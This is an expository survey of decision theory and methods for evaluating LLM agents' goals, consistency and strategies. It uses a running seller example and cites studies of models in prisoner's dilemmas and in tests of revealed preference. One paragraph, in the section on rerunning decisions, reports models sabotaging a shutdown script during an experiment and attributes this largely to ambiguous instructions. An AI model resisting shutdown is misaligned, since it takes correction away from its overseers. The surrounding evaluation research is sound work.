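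Wei Dai proposed a similar idea for AI systems in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which became known as updateless decision theory. The AI has access to its own source code and considers what would follow from each possible output, everywhere that code runs or someone predicts it. In one example, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the AI for $100. On tails, it pays the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 per toss on average, so an updateless agent hands over the $100 even after it has seen heads and can no longer win anything. In the later, policy-level version, as McAllister (2011) describes it in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, picks the best one, and follows it from then on.

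In Yudkowsky and Soares's closely related functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. The agent assumes that accurate predictions of the function would change with the output, but that things merely correlated with it would not. Suppose sellers in rich districts are firmer and also get higher offers because their customers have more money. Becoming firmer wouldn't raise anyone's offers there, so a functional decision theorist would see no reason to refuse $12. Under evidential decision theory, where an agent picks the act that would be the best news about its situation, the correlation alone could count in favor of refusing.

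### The causal objection

Under causal decision theory, an agent should judge an act only by its effects. By the time the seller sees a $12 offer, the buyer has already predicted how the seller will respond, so any benefit from being a firm seller has been secured or lost. Accepting the offer earns the seller $2, while refusing it earns nothing.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the theory with a case of blackmail. The victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 and knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. Functional decision theory says the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

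Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a causal decision theorist would gladly accept a binding commitment if someone offered it early enough, and that an agent that predictably acts as if it were bound gets the same benefit without one. They also point out that such agents end up richer. Schwarz answers that this depends on which agents are compared. Among sellers facing a $12 offer, those who accept earn $2 and those who refuse earn nothing. Across all offers from a 90% accurate buyer, sellers who would refuse $12 average $7.20, while those who would accept it average $2.60. Schwarz agrees that an engineer choosing a decision rule for an agent would care about the second comparison, but notes that the agent could also meet someone who punishes agents for following that rule.

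Parfit thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition, but that this doesn't make the resulting acts rational. In one of his examples, someone on an island has enslaved him by threatening to blow them both up, and always carries out threats. Parfit frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. The other person later forgets about this change and threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit refuses, and they both die. He considers the change rational but not the refusal, and calls this "rational irrationality".

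*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) suggests that the dispute is partly about what the agent is choosing. It treats functional decision theory as a variant of causal decision theory in which the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and which uses a logical notion of causation. An evaluator only needs to know whether the policy behind a refusal was a good one to build, given how well others could predict the agent, and doesn't have to settle which choice is rational.

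Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for working out what depends on an agent's decision function. An agent that follows their theory could still base a commitment on a mistake, for example by refusing $12 because it wrongly believes the buyer predicted its choice.

### Emotions as commitment devices

Schwarz offers another way to build an agent that resists blackmail, by keeping causal decision theory and changing what the agent wants. If the agent is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, refusing is its best choice, and a blackmailer who knows this will not threaten it.

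The economist Robert Frank developed this idea at length in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Frank imagines someone with a $200 briefcase that an acquaintance would like to steal. Going to court to recover it would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so a thief could expect a purely self-interested owner to give it up. An owner known to become furious would go to court anyway, and so is less likely to lose the briefcase. Anger serves the same purpose as Schelling's bet by changing what the owner wants at the moment of choice. Others can predict this anger because emotional signs such as blushing are hard to fake.

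In Frank's account, preference and commitment can both explain the same action. The owner goes to court out of anger, and the anger persists because it usually protects people who feel it. A language model could have a similar trait if its training rewarded firmness, but it can't reveal that trait by blushing. Its firmness protects it only if others can discover it another way, such as by testing the model or reading its instructions.

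### Testing whether predictability matters

If the seller still refuses $12 in an unobserved last round, and reruns rule out a slip, the cause could be a commitment, a preference or a misunderstanding. A better way to separate them is to test whether the refusal depends on how well the buyer can predict the seller.

An evaluator could present the same last-round offer of $12 in two scenarios. In the first, the buyer has read the seller's code, and such buyers predict the seller's response correctly 90% of the time. In the second, the buyer chose its price knowing nothing about the seller. A seller that has worked out the best policy refuses in the first scenario and accepts in the second. A seller that dislikes low prices, or is mistaken about its own cost, refuses in both.

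The code-reading buyer should be fallible, because a perfect one would never offer $12 to a firm seller, and a firm seller that received such an offer might suspect a test. The uninformed buyer should still choose the price. If a coin flip set it, a seller that resents stingy people would have nobody to resent and might accept for that reason.

The evaluator can also vary the buyer's accuracy to find where the seller switches. The switch should come at about 57% accuracy when the higher offer is $18 and at 62.5% when it is $15. A simple misunderstanding is unlikely to produce that pattern. If the seller refuses at every level of accuracy, the result is less informative. The seller may be wrong about its costs, or it may have a fixed price floor or something like Frank's anger. Either of the last two could benefit it in a market where most buyers can predict it.

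### Evidence from language models

The closest experiment to this test varied how similar the players were said to be, instead of their access to each other's code. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, told them how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. A player that expects a similar partner to decide as it does has a selfish reason to cooperate. In the team's formal model, a player considering defection expects the other to defect as well with probability b. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected payoff from defecting is 5 − 4b, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is stable once b reaches 1/2.

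Six of the nine models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always did at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. Those six almost always defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity, so a general tendency to cooperate is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason that it had no influence over the other player, as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated above that level. None of the theories here would explain why it stopped cooperating at higher similarity.

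Some of this cooperation may be a reaction to the wording. Three models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to random scores. A test of predictability therefore needs a condition in which the information is worthless, to check whether the agent ignores it.

Earlier work mostly asked models for their opinions, often on Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a player can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the $1,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, while an evidential or functional one takes only the closed box. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of such questions and found that more capable models were more likely to take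 only the closed box. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 found a similar trend toward evidential decision theory.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal poll from early 2026, with only a few answers per model and prompts that asked for a "personal" view. All seven models took one box in Newcomb's problem. When the prize fell from $1 million to $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. With a 99% accurate predictor and the smaller prize, taking one box is worth about $991 on average and taking both about $1,010, so an evidential or functional decision theorist should switch as well. The post therefore seems wrong to treat switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle. Grok 4 did the same calculation and still took one box, which is harder to defend.

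Training can change these views. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. They disguised the games as situations such as price wars, fishing disputes and motor races. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points, or 10 in some versions, and the other lost 1.

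The model made 16 attempts at each prompt per training step. The researchers scored each attempt by its average result against the other 15, then reinforced those that beat the group average. This favors defection even though defection leaves the group worse off. If 90% of a large group cooperates in the 2-point version, cooperators average 0.8 points and defectors average 1.8. But each member gets 1 point if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects.

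After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked which theory is correct. The researchers also gave it 130 attitude questions from Oesterheld and colleagues' collection. Its answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side on 24 questions and the other way on only 2. When asked whether cooperating with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it said yes in 18 of 20 trials, up from none before training.

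An agent that accepts a last-round $12 from a buyer that has read its code may therefore be applying a habit from training, without having considered whether firmness would have earned it a better offer. It is unclear how common this is. The researchers designed the games to produce the effect with few resources and don't expect commercial training to copy them directly. When asked the same question about the correct theory, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 trials.

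## Testing whether an agent's choices fit a stable goal

A seller that refuses $12 when nobody is watching and no further trade can follow may want something besides money. If so, its other choices should fit the same goal. Economists check this with revealed preference, inferring what an agent wants from its choices and asking whether a single stable goal could explain them all. The evaluator doesn't have to guess the goal in advance.

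### The axiom and the efficiency index

Suppose an LLM agent buys coffee and tea for an office and spends $12 each day. On Monday coffee costs $1 a pack and tea $2, and the agent buys 2 packs of coffee and 5 of tea. On Tuesday coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and it buys 5 packs of coffee and 2 of tea.

On Monday, the agent paid $12 for a bundle of coffee and tea when it could have bought Tuesday's bundle for $9, so it must have preferred Monday's bundle. But on Tuesday it chose the other bundle, even though Monday's would have cost $9 that day. If the agent always prefers more coffee and more tea to less, no stable goal can explain both purchases.

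The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of choices. If an agent picks A when it could afford B, and B when it could afford C, then A ranks at least as high as C. The agent must then never pick C when A would have cost less.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if the choices all maximize some single utility function. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if an agent passes this check, no other test of the same choices can show that it wasn't maximizing something. But many utility functions may fit those choices, so passing doesn't identify the agent's goal.

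One careless purchase is enough to violate GARP, so economists usually measure how serious the violations are. Afriat's efficiency index relaxes the test by a factor e between 0 and 1. A rejected bundle counts as worse than the chosen one only if it cost less than e times what the agent spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the office example, the agent spent $12 each time and each rejected bundle cost $9, so the index is 0.75. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) calls the index the most common measure of how close choices come to full rationality, and treats a score of 0.9 as 90% efficiency.

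Another measure is how much a trader could make from the inconsistency. The trader buys Tuesday's bundle at Monday's prices for $9 and sells it to the agent on Tuesday for $12, then does the reverse with Monday's bundle. The trader earns $6, or 25% of the $24 the agent spends. Andrews notes that such "money pump" measures avoid some objections to Afriat's index, but can jump when the agent's choices change slightly.

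### Generous and mistaken agents can both pass

An unselfish agent can pass the test. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), the economists James Andreoni and John Miller asked people to divide tokens between themselves and a stranger. They varied the price of giving by changing what a token was worth to each person. For example, a participant might have to give up $1 for the stranger to receive $2, or give up $2 for the stranger to receive $1. About nine in ten participants made choices that satisfied GARP. Many of them gave money away, and their choices fit a stable goal that gave some weight to the stranger's payoff.

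A seller that turns down $12 because it dislikes unfair splits can also pass this test, as long as it is consistent about how much profit it will give up for fairness.

A seller that is wrong about its costs can pass too. If it believes that a $10 good costs it $13, it will refuse every offer below $13 and accept every offer above, so its choices won't contradict each other. An agent that follows a crude habit can also pass. Suppose the office buyer spends its whole budget on the first item on the list. If that item is always coffee, the buyer's index is a perfect 1, because its choices fit the goal of owning as much coffee as possible. Shuffling the list would expose the habit, but an evaluator would think to do that only if they suspected it.

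A high score is evidence against frequent slips. A seller that answers at random will eventually contradict itself if the evaluator asks enough questions and the budgets overlap enough to make contradictions possible.

### When the options are policies

An agent that is playing well can also fail the test. For example, a seller might take $12 from a stranger and refuse $12 from a regular buyer. If the options are "sell one unit for $12" and "don't sell", the seller has ranked each above the other.

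The contradiction disappears if the options are policies. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a regular buyer, once refused, will offer $18 from then on. By the earlier formulas, always accepting $12 is worth $20 in total, and refusing once is worth $72. With a stranger who will never return, accepting is worth $2 and refusing is worth nothing. The seller picks the more valuable policy both times, so the single goal of making money explains both answers.

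Amartya Sen argued more generally in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether two choices conflict without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. A dinner guest who sees one apple left in the bowl politely takes nothing, but takes one when there are two. The guest is consistently avoiding taking the last apple, even though the choices seem to show a preference for nothing over an apple and then for an apple over nothing. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but goes home when offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option reveals something about the host.

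The office buyer's choices may have a similar explanation. It bought more of whichever drink cost more, as an agent would if it took a high price as a sign of quality.

But every agent passes if an evaluator can redefine the options after seeing the choices. If "$12 from a buyer on Monday" and "$12 from a buyer on Tuesday" count as different goods, no two choices ever conflict. Distinguishing regulars from strangers is a better defense of the seller because it implies something nobody has observed yet, for instance that the seller will accept $12 from a regular who is about to leave town. An evaluator should decide what counts as the same option before running the test, and allow a finer distinction only if it also implies behavior that hasn't yet been observed.

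### Results with language models

In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran the first well-known test of this kind on a language model. They gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risky investments, payments at different dates, sharing with others, and food. According to Andrews, the average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people score in comparable experiments. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the model is old and the test was small. Each task involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, so the model had fewer chances to contradict itself than it would in a larger test.

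A harder test produced much weaker results. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) put five moral questions to 39 models, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 160 rounds, a model chose one complete set of answers from a restricted list, which served as a budget. Seror then compared each model's consistency with that of 1,000 simulated records of random choice from the same lists. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of the random records. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have reached that level, so some models were choosing systematically, but the other 32 were not clearly distinguishable from random choosers at that level.

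The set-up may have made the models look worse than they are. The prompt told them to reply with only an option number, but one model added that its answer was "just a random selection" because it had no personal preferences. Other models sometimes refused to answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring that problem separately with a "completeness index", the probability that a model picks something on the menu.

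Forcing a choice can also create the appearance of a preference. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Mazeika and colleagues made models choose which country's citizens to save. A model without a preference still had to name a country, so weak verbal associations might have determined its answer. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The paper also cites work by Ajayi and colleagues, who improved one of the options. A model that picks A over B should still pick A when A gets better, but models at every level of capability often didn't.

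An evaluator should be cautious about applying any published score to a new agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

*Revealed Rationality* explains how to design a better test, though it doesn't test any models. An evaluator automatically generates many budget problems with randomly drawn prices and words each problem in several ways. If the agent changes its choice when only the wording changes, the resulting contradictions count against it. The agent also keeps one role throughout a batch of problems. This matters for agents that act on behalf of others, because they should bargain differently for a patient owner than for an impatient one.

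Andrews proposes a similar check on beliefs, which matter here because a reputation strategy depends on what the seller expects buyers to do. Suppose the seller says there is a 70% chance that a buyer will return and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that the buyer won't. It should then be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the buyer returns and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if not. Anyone who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not the buyer returns. A seller whose forecasts can be exploited like this may still be trying to build a reputation, but its calculation of whether refusing will be profitable is unlikely to be sound.

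### Separating inability from preference

An agent that keeps making a choice that looks bad may be unable to do better. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) check for this in *EconEvals* by giving each model three scores. The "litmus" score measures how the model trades off two conflicting goals, and the reliability score measures how steady that trade-off is. The competency score measures how well the model does on the same or a very similar task with a single, clear goal.

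One of their tests asks a model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. They ask each question 20 times, reversing the order of the answers half the time. The litmus score is the annual interest rate that best fits the choices. To measure competency, the researchers tell the model which interest rate the user wants it to apply and count how often it chooses correctly.

In another test, the model assigns four workers to tasks over 30 periods. Giving the largest tasks to the most productive workers raises the company's revenue but makes pay unequal, while equalizing pay lowers revenue to about 30% below the maximum. The model must pursue both high revenue and equal pay, but the prompt doesn't specify which matters more. A litmus score of 1 means the model pursued only revenue, and 0 means it pursued only equality. The competency score is measured by giving the model one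 goal at a time.

These are the results of the worker test for five of the 16 models:

| Model | Trade-off (0 = equality, 1 = revenue) | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Claude 4.5 Opus gave up a large share of the revenue, but poor scheduling is unlikely to be the reason, because its competency score shows that it could raise revenue when told to. When it had to decide for itself, it chose equality nearly every time. An evaluator who looked only at revenue might mistake that choice for poor scheduling. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was just as capable but tended to favor revenue. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, poor scheduling may explain part of the result.

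Claude 4.1 Opus is harder to interpret. It was capable, but its individual runs all scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so its average of 0.19 predicts any single run poorly. It may have read the two conflicting goals differently in different runs, or it may have had no settled view and committed to one side early in each run. These explanations can't be distinguished from a low reliability score alone.

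An evaluator can test the seller the same way by repeating the $12 offer and adding that the seller's only goal is to make as much money as possible from this one sale. If the seller now accepts, it can do the arithmetic, and something else caused its earlier refusal. If it still refuses, it may be wrong about its cost. Acceptance doesn't rule out every misunderstanding, however, because the added sentence may have corrected one. A seller that had wrongly assumed the buyer would return would also accept once told that only this sale counts.

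The models' preferences in *EconEvals* were fairly robust to irrelevant changes. When the team varied the user's name across 36 versions of the money question, differences between the six models explained 97.9% of the variation in scores, and the names had no significant effect. Other researchers now use similar scores to decide which models to study. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) requires a model to reach 95% accuracy on a set of economic reasoning problems, and to answer consistently when asked the same survey question ten times, before it interprets the model's attitude to risk.

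### Rerunning the same decision

Reliability scores require running an agent more than once, which is easy with a language model but nearly impossible with a person, who remembers the first attempt. In their *Hot Mess* study, Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance between reruns rather than from bias². They ran each multiple-choice question 30 times, with three attempts after each of ten different sets of worked examples. In the programming tests, they recorded which automatic checks the model's code passed in each run.

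Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Longer reasoning also mattered within a single question, where attempts with more reasoning than usual were considerably more scattered but about as accurate. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged and left the bias unchanged.

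A model can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a new version cuts bias² from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.20 to 0.08. Its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to the terminology for a related reason, arguing that the paper and its publicity switch between this technical measure and the everyday meaning of "incoherent". According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the finding about long reasoning may come from the questions, because a long argument can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model is reasoning.

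The models that Hägele and colleagues tested in the summer of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3) are also old by now. The method still works for newer agents, but an evaluator should measure the scatter again rather than assume the same rates.

Graham and colleagues found far less inconsistency in more recent models when they removed two harmless causes of it. A question may be ambiguous, so different runs interpret it differently, or the model may be indifferent between the answers. For example, a seller that makes no profit at $10 has no reason to answer a $10 offer the same way every time. They wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had a clearly desirable answer, asked each 20 times, and had another model sort the replies into incompatible positions. They express the result as an effective number of positions. If 19 replies agree and one conflicts, the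 score is about 1.2, and an even split between two positions scores 2. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06. Models deliberately trained on narrow bad habits, such as writing insecure code, were much less consistent.

Ambiguous instructions can make a misunderstanding look like a sinister preference. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models were told to solve a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. When other researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, most of the resistance disappeared.

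Rerunning the seller many times is a good way to detect its slips. If it slips 3% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that 30 reruns will contain no slips, and about a 5% chance that 100 reruns will contain none. If an evaluator sees an odd refusal and the seller then accepts in nearly all of 100 reruns, that is strong evidence that the refusal was a slip, unless the seller was randomizing on purpose.

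Consistency is weaker evidence of intent, because a seller that is mistaken about its own cost refuses low offers just as reliably as one that has deliberately set a minimum price.

Deliberate randomizing causes the opposite problem. In the chain-store game, with the payoffs used earlier and two towns left, an ordinary chain should fight a new rival with probability 1/9 and otherwise share the market. If the evaluator treats sharing as correct, 89% of the chain's error is variance, so its fights look like random slips. If the evaluator treats fighting as correct, only 11% of the error is variance, and the same chain appears to be systematically wrong, even though it is randomizing correctly in both cases.

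Researchers can recognize a deliberate mixture by checking whether it changes as the theory predicts. In 30 reruns with two towns left, 30 with three and 30 with four, the chain should fight about 3, 10 and 23 times respectively. A constant rate of slips would produce about the same number of fights in each set. Researchers who fit whole strategies to a record of play also have to allow for slips, usually by estimating how often they happen.

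### Why behavior alone can't separate goals from planning errors

All of these tests assume that the agent is at least trying to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's result, discussed earlier, shows that without some such assumption, any goal fits any behavior, given a suitable account of how the agent turns goals into actions. They call the part of the agent that does this the planner.

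Consider again the seller that refuses $12 from regular buyers. It may want only money but greatly overestimate how much a refusal will impress them, or it may judge their reactions correctly and want their respect. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by telling the seller that regulars never raise their offers, provided the seller updates its beliefs when given clear information. If such a seller then accepts, its earlier refusal was a mistake about buyers. But a seller that wanted only money and could never give up its mistaken belief would keep refusing, exactly like one that wanted respect.

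Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such odd planners. Any full explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the agent's behavior, so it can't be much simpler than a bare description of that behavior. "The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and does it" is hardly longer than the bare description, so it is close to the simplest explanation possible. A realistic account of human or machine wants and biases is probably longer. Passing GARP doesn't rule out these planners either, because a record that fits an agent maximizing some goal fits an agent minimizing the opposite goal equally well.

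In practice, quite modest assumptions from outside the data can be enough. Suppose the seller accepts 10% of $12 offers and 90% of $16 offers. Assume that it values each extra dollar equally, and that it is more likely to choose an option the better that option is for it. A standard form of the second assumption is

ln(chance of accepting / chance of refusing) = λ × (offer − r),

where r is the price at which the seller is indifferent and λ, a positive number, says how sensitive it is to money. The left side is −2.2 at $12 and +2.2 at $16, so r is $14 and λ is about 1.1. The estimate also makes a prediction that an evaluator can check, namely that the seller will accept $13 about a quarter of the time. If λ could be negative, the same numbers would describe a seller that hates money and usually picks what it likes less. Only the assumption that λ is positive excludes this.

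Methods like this work reasonably well on people. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, used records of laboratory games in which two players each chose repeatedly between two actions. Noti hid one of the payoffs, estimated it from how often the players had chosen each action, and compared the estimate with the true value. Four methods that allow for known human errors, including the formula above, were more accurate than a method that assumes perfectly rational play.

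Noti compared four methods of estimating a player's payoff with one based on regret. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by repeating its best single action throughout, with the other player's moves unchanged. The regret-based method assumes only that players tend toward actions with lower regret. Its estimates were very close to the true payoff less often than those of the other four methods, but it made fewer large errors and had the lowest mean squared error.

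These estimates don't show why the seller is indifferent at $14. It may value refusing at $4, or it may believe that the good costs $14. An evaluator needs evidence about the seller's beliefs to tell which. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, show how to check whether a model's stated beliefs can be the ones it acts on. They asked models for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If a model bases its diagnosis on the stated probability, the diagnosis should add no information about whether the patient is ill. If it does add information, the model used something that its stated probability left out. According to Andrews, they found violations. So a seller that says its cost is $10 may be acting on a different figure.

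The regret method has a more serious problem with strategic agents, because it ignores how a partner would respond to different moves. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate for 100 rounds and earn 3 points each per round, for a total of 300 each. With the partner's moves unchanged, constant defection would have earned 500, so each player has a regret of 200. But a tit-for-tat partner would have retaliated, and constant defection would have earned only 104. The players may therefore care only about points, even though an analyst who trusts the method would conclude that they value mutual cooperation at 5 points or more.

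The problem hardly arises in Noti's data, because the games there have no cooperative outcome of this kind to sustain. It could arise constantly with LLM agents in repeated games, and it would make reputation strategies look like tastes. An analyst can avoid it only by considering explanations in which the partner's future moves depend on the agent's own, which means comparing whole policies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

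## Estimating an agent's strategy from its record of play

To compare whole policies, an evaluator needs to score each one by how well it matches what the agent did, allowing for slips. The standard tool is strategy frequency estimation, which the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011 for experiments on people.

### Scoring a record against each strategy

The researcher starts with a list of candidate strategies, such as always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The method assumes that every player follows one of them but slips with probability γ in each round. For each player and each candidate, the researcher goes through the record round by round and works out what the candidate would have done, given everything that had happened up to then. If the player's move matches in m rounds and differs in n, the likelihood of the record under that strategy is

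P = (1 − γ)ᵐ × γⁿ.

The last step estimates how common each strategy is. If πₖ is the share of players who follow strategy k and Pᵢₖ is the likelihood of player i's record under it, a computer searches for the shares and the slip rate that maximize

Σᵢ ln(Σₖ πₖPᵢₖ).

Suppose the slip rate is 5% and an agent plays 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Its partner defects only in round 10, and the agent defects only in round 11. Tit-for-tat prescribes all 20 of the agent's moves, so the likelihood of the record under that strategy is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.358. Under always-cooperate, the agent's defection must be a slip, so the likelihood is 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.019. The record is therefore 19 times as likely under tit-for-tat.

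Now suppose the agent still defects only once, but in round 14 instead of round 11. Tit-for-tat can explain this record only with two slips, because the agent failed to retaliate in round 11 and then defected unprovoked in round 14. Always-cooperate still needs only one slip, so it now explains the record 19 times better than tit-for-tat does.

| Strategy | Slips needed if the agent defects in round 11 | Slips needed if it defects in round 14 |
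|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 2 |
| Forgiver | 0 | 2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 3 |
| Grim trigger | 9 | 9 |

If agents slip with probability γ, a single defection right after the opponent defects is (1 − γ)/γ times as likely from a tit-for-tat player as from one that always cooperates. That ratio is 99 if agents slip 1% of the time, but only 4 if they slip 20% of the time. The probability that this agent plays tit-for-tat also depends on how common the strategy is. If nine in ten similar agents always cooperate and the rest play tit-for-tat, a ratio of 19 (a 5% slip rate) makes tit-for-tat only about 68% likely.

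Suppose ten agents each face one defection, and six retaliate at once while four never do. With the slip rate held at 5%, the best estimate is that 61% play tit-for-tat and 39% always cooperate. The estimate differs slightly from 60% because slips occur in both directions. At any one defection, 95% of tit-for-tat players retaliate, and 5% of the others do so by accident. With a tit-for-tat share of 61%, the expected retaliation rate is six in ten, which matches the record.

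### Lenient and forgiving players

A player who doesn't retaliate may still have a strategy for dealing with defectors. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with noise, so that a player who meant to cooperate sometimes defected by accident. People cooperated substantially more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, and in those games cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were "lenient", meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. Many were also "forgiving" and tried to return to cooperation after punishing. FORRT's replication database lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

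Leniency makes sense when accidents are common, because a single defection is then weak evidence of bad intent. But a lenient player can look like one that never retaliates. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it would have ignored the defection in round 10. To learn whether an agent can be exploited without limit, an evaluator should therefore look for places where the agent's partner defected at least twice in a row.

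Language models can adjust to noise too. Pal and colleagues describe an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 normally refused to cooperate again after one defection. When the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes, it became willing to resume cooperating.

### What the method takes for granted

The results depend heavily on the list of candidate strategies. If a researcher lists only always-defect and tit-for-tat, the method will assign every player to one or the other, even if nobody plays either. *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2022) makes this point and shows that the usual lists leave out something important. It reanalyzes 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments on people and fits 1,046 combinations of strategies that mostly prescribe a definite move in each situation, apart from slips.

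A much simpler model, in which some people always defect and others choose partly at random, did at least as well. The second group cooperates 90% of the time after mutual cooperation, 30% after only one player cooperated, and 10% after mutual defection. Backhaus and Breitmoser did not tune these percentages to the data. If their model is right, much of what earlier studies counted as slips was part of the players' policies. An evaluator should therefore be wary of a high estimated slip rate, which may mean that the right strategy was missing from the list.

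Some researchers estimate strategies without a list of candidates. In *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) had 188 people play 100 rounds, grouped those who behaved alike, and fitted a statistical model to each group. Among people who kept the same partner, they found behavior close to always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. They also concluded that records of fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture people learning the game.

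Grouping agents by how they play can produce types that don't exist. Backhaus and Breitmoser simulated 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times, then sorted them by how often they got heads. The sorting always produced at least three types, including one that seemed to get heads 15% of the time and another 85%. The same can happen with agents that have faced a rare situation only a few times.

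Strategy frequency estimation also normally assumes that everyone in a group makes errors equally often in every situation. That is doubtful even for people. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel report in *Online Appendix for Beliefs in Repeated Games* that people who play grim trigger make fewer errors as they gain experience. An LLM agent might make more errors late in a long task, and a single average error rate would then give too much weight to its odd moves near the end.

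A misunderstanding violates the assumption more seriously, because it produces the same error every time. Suppose an agent means to cooperate in every round but has the two actions reversed. It defects in every round, so always-defect fits its record perfectly, with no slips.

Finally, no estimate can separate strategies that prescribe the same moves throughout the record. Tit-for-tat and Forgiver need the same number of slips in both columns of the table above, because they differ only after mutual defection and the agent never experienced any. More rounds without mutual defection wouldn't help separate them.

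### Estimates for language models

One way around this is to give the agent a partner that defects often. In a 2025 study, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against a partner that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They ran each set-up 100 times and scored the models on traits such as forgiveness and retaliation, but did not estimate shares of strategies. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, Llama 3 behaved much like grim trigger, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did not retaliate even when the partner cooperated less than 30% of the time.

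A partner that plays at random or always defects doesn't respond to what the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by cooperating. It has no evidence of this at first, so some early cooperation may be a reasonable experiment. But when Llama 2 was given the whole history of a game against a partner that always defected, it began to cooperate unconditionally after round 50. By then it had ample evidence that cooperation would gain it nothing, so its behavior is hard to explain as a reputation strategy.

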